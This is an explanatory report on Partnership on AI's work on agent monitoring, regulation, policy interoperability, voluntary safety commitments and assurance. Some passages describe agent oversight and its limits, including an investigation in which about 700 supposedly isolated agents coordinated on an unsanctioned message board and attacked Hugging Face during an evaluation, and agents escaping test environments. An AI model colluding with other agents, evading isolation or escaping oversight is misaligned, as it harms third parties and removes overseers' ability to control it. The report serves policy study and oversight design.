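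Other researchers have run into the same obstacle. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) describes a method for detecting changes in an agent's pattern of actions. If a framework hides intermediate steps or tool calls, the method captures only part of the agent's behavior. It was tested on only three tasks, which each framework ran once. *Agent System Operations* (2026), which compares monitoring tools, warns that the signals they collect may be inadequate even for detecting anomalies, let alone finding the cause.

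A common format would help. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets standards for monitoring software, describes in *AI Agent Observability* an effort to get frameworks including LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen to report their activity in a standard way. PAI's finding suggests that this effort had not solved the problem by late 2026. In the meantime, a company can test its agent before launch by putting one refund through it and asking somebody who wasn't watching to reconstruct each step from the log. If that person can't, an automated monitor probably won't be able to follow the steps either.

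In announcing its European steering committee, Partnership on AI (PAI) referred to a "forthcoming AI Agents Monitoring Framework", but its resource library lists nothing under that name between October 2025 and early October 2026. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on agents with ideas similar to PAI's. The report's ten principles include auditability, runtime assurance, interruptibility and human oversight. This overlap doesn't show that its contributors drew on PAI's work, or that any company has used PAI's procedure.

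### When the alarm reaches a person

Calling in a person helps only if that person notices the problem, understands it and can still act. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which cites PAI's report, classifies 12 ways that interactions between people and agents go wrong, including failures that go undetected and failed interventions or handoffs. Raters largely agreed on which cases belonged in those two categories, with scores of 0.80 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that the failures are recognisable, but it doesn't show how common they are.

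They are likely to be common, because an agent can take many steps in the time a person needs to read one alarm, and a reviewer who has dismissed several false alarms will probably pay less attention to the next. According to RWATimes, PAI accepts in its report that human oversight is becoming harder to scale, and that researchers know too little about how well it works with agents in real use. Companies seem to be returning to it anyway. The 56% that Plumb reported for August 2026 was down from 75% in July, although a change that large in a month may partly reflect who answered the survey.

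It makes sense to require human approval for a small number of important actions and let software halt the agent in other cases. A second AI system could also supervise the agent. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests this by stopping an agent before each irreversible action and showing the supervisor the task, the tools, the steps so far and the proposed action. The supervisor can let the agent proceed or, once per run, replace the action. Missed mistakes and harmful interruptions both count against the supervisor. This is a better test than counting only caught failures, because a supervisor that stopped every action would catch every failure but make the agent useless.

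Checking agents one at a time may also miss what they do together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. PAI's 2025 report left complex interactions between agents for later research, so a company that runs many agents needs more than the report's three-step procedure.

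### Applying existing international law

Agents can also cause harm across borders, for example by interfering in an election or disrupting critical infrastructure. *AI Agents & Global Governance*, Partnership on AI's paper of 16 September, looks at how far governments could address such harm with existing tools that apply to every country. It considers international law, non-binding global norms, and bodies that can hold governments to account, particularly in the United Nations system.

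Suppose a company's agent disrupts a neighbouring country's power grid. International law requires governments to respect other states' sovereignty and prevent cross-border harm, so the neighbour could accuse the company's home government of failing to prevent the damage. It could also raise the matter at the United Nations. But international law doesn't directly bind the company. National law would determine whether the company, the model's developer or the person who gave the instruction should pay for the damage, and the two countries' laws might conflict.

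PAI itself acknowledges the problems of weak enforcement, unclear liability and conflicting domestic frameworks. It argues that companies should follow international standards to earn the trust of users, investors and regulators. It also wants companies to call out unlawful behaviour by states, which would be difficult for a company that sells agents to the government concerned. Existing law can be used without negotiating a new treaty, and it gives governments a basis for complaint, but it offers much less to a person who has suffered harm and wants compensation.

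### Regulating now or later

Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance*, published on 30 September, advises governments to gather evidence before writing prescriptive rules. PAI argued that nobody knew enough about how people would use agents or what the effects would be. It also thought there was time to prepare, because reliability and security problems were holding back adoption.

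The paper sets 12 main research questions and 45 detailed ones. They cover how agents work, how people use them, what impact they have, and which interventions are effective. A government studying refund agents might first find out how many shops use them. It could then measure how often the agents reject valid claims, and test whether requiring human approval makes these rejections less frequent.

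PAI favours sandboxes and testbeds for this kind of work, where companies can try new systems under a regulator's supervision. A regulator could have an agent process the same claims with and without human approval and compare the results. The regulator would learn less about how the agent handles determined fraudsters or millions of customers, because those conditions are hard to reproduce in a trial.

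interface, a European think tank, makes the case for acting sooner. It proposes five levels of autonomy for agents and argues that responsibility should move from users to developers and other upstream companies as users lose control. Its model is Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from a car's occupant to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. On this view, lawmakers "do not need to wait". The comparison with cars is imperfect, since an agent may combine one company's model, another's framework and a third's tools, and the model may be an open one that its provider no longer controls. But that is also a reason to settle liability early, before each company can blame the others.

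PAI's own failure detection report partly supports this position. In it, PAI questioned whether market and policy incentives would be enough to get companies to adopt monitoring, and a firm that skips it can undercut one that pays for it. According to RWATimes, PAI also uses the report to call for clearer liability rules, incentives to report incidents, and guidance on what records regulators expect.

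The best argument for waiting is that a detailed rule could lock in poor technology. If a law had required every agent to have a monitor like the one in the August 2026 study, companies would have had to pay for a system that missed 29% of failures and needed recalibrating for each deployment. This objection is much weaker against rules on liability, record-keeping and incident reporting, which don't require lawmakers to choose a monitoring method. Such rules would also produce much of the evidence PAI wants. Governments could reasonably adopt them now and set technical standards for monitors later. PAI's corporate funders would benefit from a longer delay, which is a reason to examine PAI's argument closely, but not to dismiss it.

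Governments are also running out of the time that PAI thought they had to prepare rules for agents. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published by the OECD's AI policy observatory, notes that agents' escapes from test environments have intensified the debate about AI risk. *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Union's AI Office sent its first enforcement requests under the AI Act, which went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned breaches involving agents. The requests don't establish that either company broke the law, but a regulator has now begun applying binding rules to agents while the research that PAI called for is still under way.

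## Aligning policy and checking voluntary commitments

A company that offers one foundation model worldwide may have to describe its safety work to many governments, each with slightly different requests. Partnership on AI (PAI) has tried since 2023 to align these requests, and more recently it has begun to check what companies disclose voluntarily. Much of this work is timed around international AI summits.

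### The Policy Forum

PAI holds its Policy Forum shortly before a summit so that officials hear from companies, researchers and campaigners before meeting each other. The first took place in London on 24 and 25 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to PAI's *The AI Community Must Align on Safety*, it was part of the AI Fringe, a series of independent events around the summit. PAI lists speakers from the British, Australian, German and Singaporean governments, from DeepMind and Meta, and from smaller organisations such as Data Privacy Brasil and the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media.

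Much of the discussion concerned the public. *Engaging the Public in AI's Journey* (Wright, 2023), an account by an attendee from a PAI partner organisation, describes a talk by David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute about citizens' juries. The jurors had cared more about fairness, safety and bias than the researchers expected. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media argued that people who speak an indigenous language should do the groundwork for AI services in that language. Wright left thinking that evaluators focus too much on what a model can do in the laboratory and too little on where people use it.

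PAI released its guidance for model providers at the London forum. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, then chaired a roundtable at Bletchley on what national policymakers should do about AI's risks and opportunities, according to Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*. PAI also set up a Policy Steering Committee of outside experts, which has since guided its policy papers.

The second forum took place in New York on 20 September 2024, days before the United Nations' Summit of the Future. The speakers included Renata Dwan of the UN, Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, Alan Davidson of the American agency NTIA and Kai Zenner of the European Parliament, as well as people from Microsoft, Amazon and the ACLU. Partnership on AI's *PAI, the UN, and Global AI Governance* records calls for compatible rules and for the protection of workers. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute wanted policymakers to start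 from the public interest and ask where AI fits into it, instead of giving the public interest a place in discussions about AI.

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact a few days later, committing to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. PAI wrote that Dwan's remarks had foreshadowed the text. That is weak evidence of influence, since a UN official could be expected to know its contents and governments had been negotiating it for months. PAI's accounts of the two forums mention no joint statement or pledge. The forums seem to have given PAI contacts and an audience for its papers, but outsiders can hardly measure the value of these benefits.

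PAI appears not to have held a Policy Forum in 2025. Its *Policy & Partner UNGA Activities* (2025) lists smaller events in New York that September, including a workshop, a reception and a steering committee meeting. PAI held its Partner Forum, a separate gathering for partners, in San Francisco on 21 October 2025.

### Eight frameworks compared

PAI had planned to launch a report on conflicting rules at the New York forum, but published it on 16 October 2024. The report, *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (Howell and Ifayemi, 2024), examines whether policy frameworks are "interoperable" in the documentation they call for from model providers, meaning that complying with one makes it easier for a company to comply with another.

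They chose eight frameworks:

- the European Union's AI Act
- President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI
- the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency
- Britain's AI white paper
- the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct
- the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul
- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries
- the Council of Europe's AI convention

Only the AI Act and parts of the executive order placed binding duties on model providers. The paper acknowledges that its sample mostly reflects the priorities of the Global North.

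Howell and Ifayemi sorted each framework's requirements by whether they apply during research, at release, after release or throughout. They compared the requirements with PAI's own 2023 guidance, consulted outside experts and tested their early conclusions at an online workshop in August 2024.

The comparison found no significant conflicts between the frameworks so far, largely because they had so little detail. The documents they mentioned most often were technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets and incident reports. None specified what form these should take, and most gave little idea of the contents. The clearest differences were in which models the rules covered and who got to see the documents.

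Incident reports show both problems. For example, a company might train a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and learn after release that it contributed to a patient's death.

- **EU AI Act.** The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The company must document the incident and report it to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities.
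- **Hiroshima Code.** The Code covers "the most advanced AI systems" and sets no number, so the company has to judge whether its model qualifies. If it does, the company should keep appropriate records of the incident and work towards sharing information, but the Code doesn't require it to send a report to anyone.
- **US executive order.** The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most models, twice what this one used. Even above the threshold, the order had no requirement for incident reports after release.

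The company could write one report that satisfies both the Act and the Code, so the two don't conflict. But a regulator outside Europe that relied on the Code might never receive the report. Similarly, the AI Act requires a public summary of training data, while the Code calls for companies to document their datasets but doesn't call for them to publish that documentation.

Howell and Ifayemi wanted governments to agree first on which models need extra rules. They also proposed that the G7 add detail to the Hiroshima Code in step with the EU's code of practice. The Hiroshima Code might then become detailed enough to serve as a code of practice under the AI Act. Standards bodies would write common templates, and civil society groups and people from the Global South would get financial help to take part. Eventually, national AI safety institutes might accept each other's test results.

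The report warns repeatedly against agreement on a "lowest common denominator". The danger is real because companies save money whenever rules converge, whether the shared rule is strict or lax. The report's main safeguard is to include more civil society groups in the drafting, which may not be enough if governments are competing to attract AI companies.

Part of the analysis soon became outdated, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed one of the two frameworks with binding duties. California adopted the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in its own law later that year, so the mismatch with Europe remained. Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* (2026) still described documentation efforts as fragmented and advised governments to focus on one or two established reporting frameworks, such as Hiroshima's.

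### Three kinds of voluntary instrument

While governments worked on laws, they also obtained voluntary commitments from companies. The White House secured one set in July 2023, and the British and South Korean governments secured another at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. PAI published its guidance, which is only advice, between the two.

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | PAI's 2023 guidance |
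|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; eight more in September 2023 | 16 companies; four more later | Nobody, although company staff helped draft it |
| What they promised | Test models before release, protect unreleased weights, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report on capabilities and limits | Publish a safety framework, set limits on severe risks, and halt work on a model if they can't keep it within those limits | Nothing; PAI recommends up to 22 practices |
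| Thresholds | No risk limits; promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the leading models of the time | Each company sets its own | Three levels of capability, with no numerical cut-offs |
| Deadline | None; the promises last until regulation replaces them | The Paris summit of February 2025 for the framework | None |
| Who checks | No designated body | No designated body; companies report publicly on their own progress | PAI has tracked some practices since 2025 |

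The Seoul commitments are the easiest to check because companies agreed to produce a specific document by a specific date. Outsiders can see whether the document exists, but not whether the company follows it. Most of the White House commitments concern work inside the company, such as testing, which outsiders can verify only if the company shows them the results. PAI's guidance is more detailed than either set of commitments, but companies have not promised to follow it.

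PAI was closely involved in the Paris summit, where the Seoul deadline fell. Finlay sat on its steering committee, and Partnership on AI's *Towards Global Alignment and Interoperability* (2024) announced that PAI staff would take part in all five of its working groups. France's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, had given the closing speech at the New York forum.

The new commitments at the Delhi summit in February 2026 came closer to PAI's recommendations. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026), Finlay welcomed one commitment on data about how people use AI and another on testing models in more languages and for particular uses. In its 2025 progress report, PAI had asked leading developers to share usage data. This doesn't prove that PAI's request led to the first commitment, and Finlay said there had already been some progress on sharing such data.

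### What companies have disclosed

Ten months after the Seoul deadline, 12 companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All 12 had signed the commitments, which leaves eight of the 20 signatories without a policy on METR's list. The eight include Mistral, Samsung and IBM, which is one of PAI's founders.

The published policies also vary in substance. METR found that nine of the 12 set capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Several companies' policies therefore lacked some of the main elements they had promised. These counts can't show whether a company would stop work on a profitable model.

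PAI also checks what companies tell the public about the effects of their models after release. Its 2025 report, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, set out four practices and collected more than 70 examples of them. For the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya broke the practices into 19 processes and reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. They covered 13 providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and rated progress between 2025 and 2026.

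| Practice | Progress by the leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about usage | Significant | "Limited" in one place on PAI's summary page, "moderate" in another |
| Share research on effects on society, and help others do it | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

These ratings describe change over a year, so a company could make significant progress and still disclose little. The public now has more information about how people use AI and which jobs it may affect. Companies also report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate. But Partnership on AI found that nobody outside the companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are, or how often serious incidents happen. Providers had warned about risks to entry-level workers but had published no research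 on the possible abuse of workers in their own supply chains.

A provider that runs its model on its own servers can study usage without identifying individuals. Providers of open models mostly can't study usage, so a low score for them may reflect a lack of data as well as a lack of effort.

Independent research is less encouraging than PAI's ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the transparency of foundation model developers fell in 2025 after improving the year before. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that only seven of 13 companies submitted a transparency report on their flagship model for Stanford's December 2025 index. The researchers had to prepare reports for the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. PAI's ratings and Stanford's findings can both be right, because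 PAI looked only at effects after release and covered a slightly later period. But progress on usage data doesn't mean that companies have become more open in general.

### Preparing the way for law, or delaying it

Howell and Ifayemi argue that voluntary frameworks give companies a standard they need while laws are being written. Such frameworks may also make better laws possible, because legislators can see which practices companies have managed to adopt.

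Companies began publishing safety policies voluntarily in September 2023, and the Seoul commitments spread the practice. In 2025, California's Senate Bill 53 made it a legal duty for large frontier developers, which must publish a safety framework, explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, and comply with the framework. The last requirement is the most important, because a company that ignores its own policy is now breaking the law. In Europe, signatories to the code of practice agree to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but it is still bound by the AI Act's underlying duties.

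Several of PAI's recommendations, such as documentation for downstream developers and incident reports, also have counterparts in the AI Act. PAI can't claim much credit for the Act's versions, since European lawmakers were already well into negotiating the Act when PAI published its guidance.

The opposing argument is that companies can point to a promise when legislators are considering a law, and that any law that follows may only require what companies were already doing. California's governor, for example, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The new law still lets each company choose its own thresholds, much as the Seoul commitments did. But it's impossible to know whether California would have passed a stronger law if companies had promised nothing, and companies had lobbied hard against SB 1047 for other reasons.

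There is better evidence that promises alone achieve little where disclosure is costly or embarrassing. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts* (2025), which combined a review of published evaluations with interviews, found that developers' own reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Developers tended to give such reporting low priority unless it helped sell a product or a regulator required it. Outside researchers can test a model for bias, but only the developer knows where the model's data came from or what the company's content moderators do.

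Voluntary norms therefore seem to prepare the way for law mainly where companies have already accepted the practice. Safety frameworks fit this pattern, but public data on harm does not. PAI complained in 2026 that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. A government that wants the public to know how often AI systems cause harm will probably have to require companies to publish the figures.

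### Independent assurance and the progress hub

PAI has responded to the lack of checking mainly by promoting AI assurance. Its *Shaping Global AI Governance at the 80th UNGA* (2025) defines assurance as the process of assessing whether an AI system or model is trustworthy. An outside assurer could examine evidence that a company won't publish, much as an auditor examines its accounts. The work grew out of the Paris summit, and PAI lists five papers on it between February and May 2026. Two, released for the Delhi summit, cover national assurance strategies and the obstacles facing developing economies. Two from March cover how to trust the assurers and why a company would hire one, and the May paper covers how to put assurance into practice.

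If a company chooses and pays its assurer, the assurer has a reason to be lenient. If nobody requires an assessment, the companies with the most to hide can go without one. At the Delhi session, Stephanie Ifayemi of PAI suggested matching the depth of an assessment to the stakes, linking assessments to insurance and creating professional accreditation. Insurance could help because an insurer loses money if it relies on a careless assessment.

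Cost is another obstacle, particularly for poorer countries. Ifayemi cited Stanford's HELM evaluation, which, according to Digital Watch, took 19,500 hours of processing on specialised chips. Vukosi Marivate, who works on African language technology, criticised Singapore's idea that a company could test a system once and comply everywhere. A test in English may reveal little about how a model behaves in another country's languages, and local officials may lack the means to find out. PAI's hope that safety institutes will recognise each other's results faces the same problem.

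In July 2026 PAI announced a second way of checking promises, the Global AI Progress Hub, in Geneva during the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Global Digital Compact had called for that dialogue two years earlier. PAI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) describes the hub as a public tracker where organisations report their actions, progress and results. A separate annual report will assess whether those actions make a difference. According to a PAI press release carried by the American radio station KBEW 98 Country, the hub will also follow up on promises made at international summits and should open to the public in spring 2027.

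The hub could make it much easier to see which summit promises companies have kept. But organisations will supply their own entries, and those with little to report can choose not to submit any. PAI named BBC StoryWorks and a New America project on AI for middle powers as early contributors, and neither trains frontier models. The annual report will be more useful if it also lists the companies that signed a commitment and submitted nothing.
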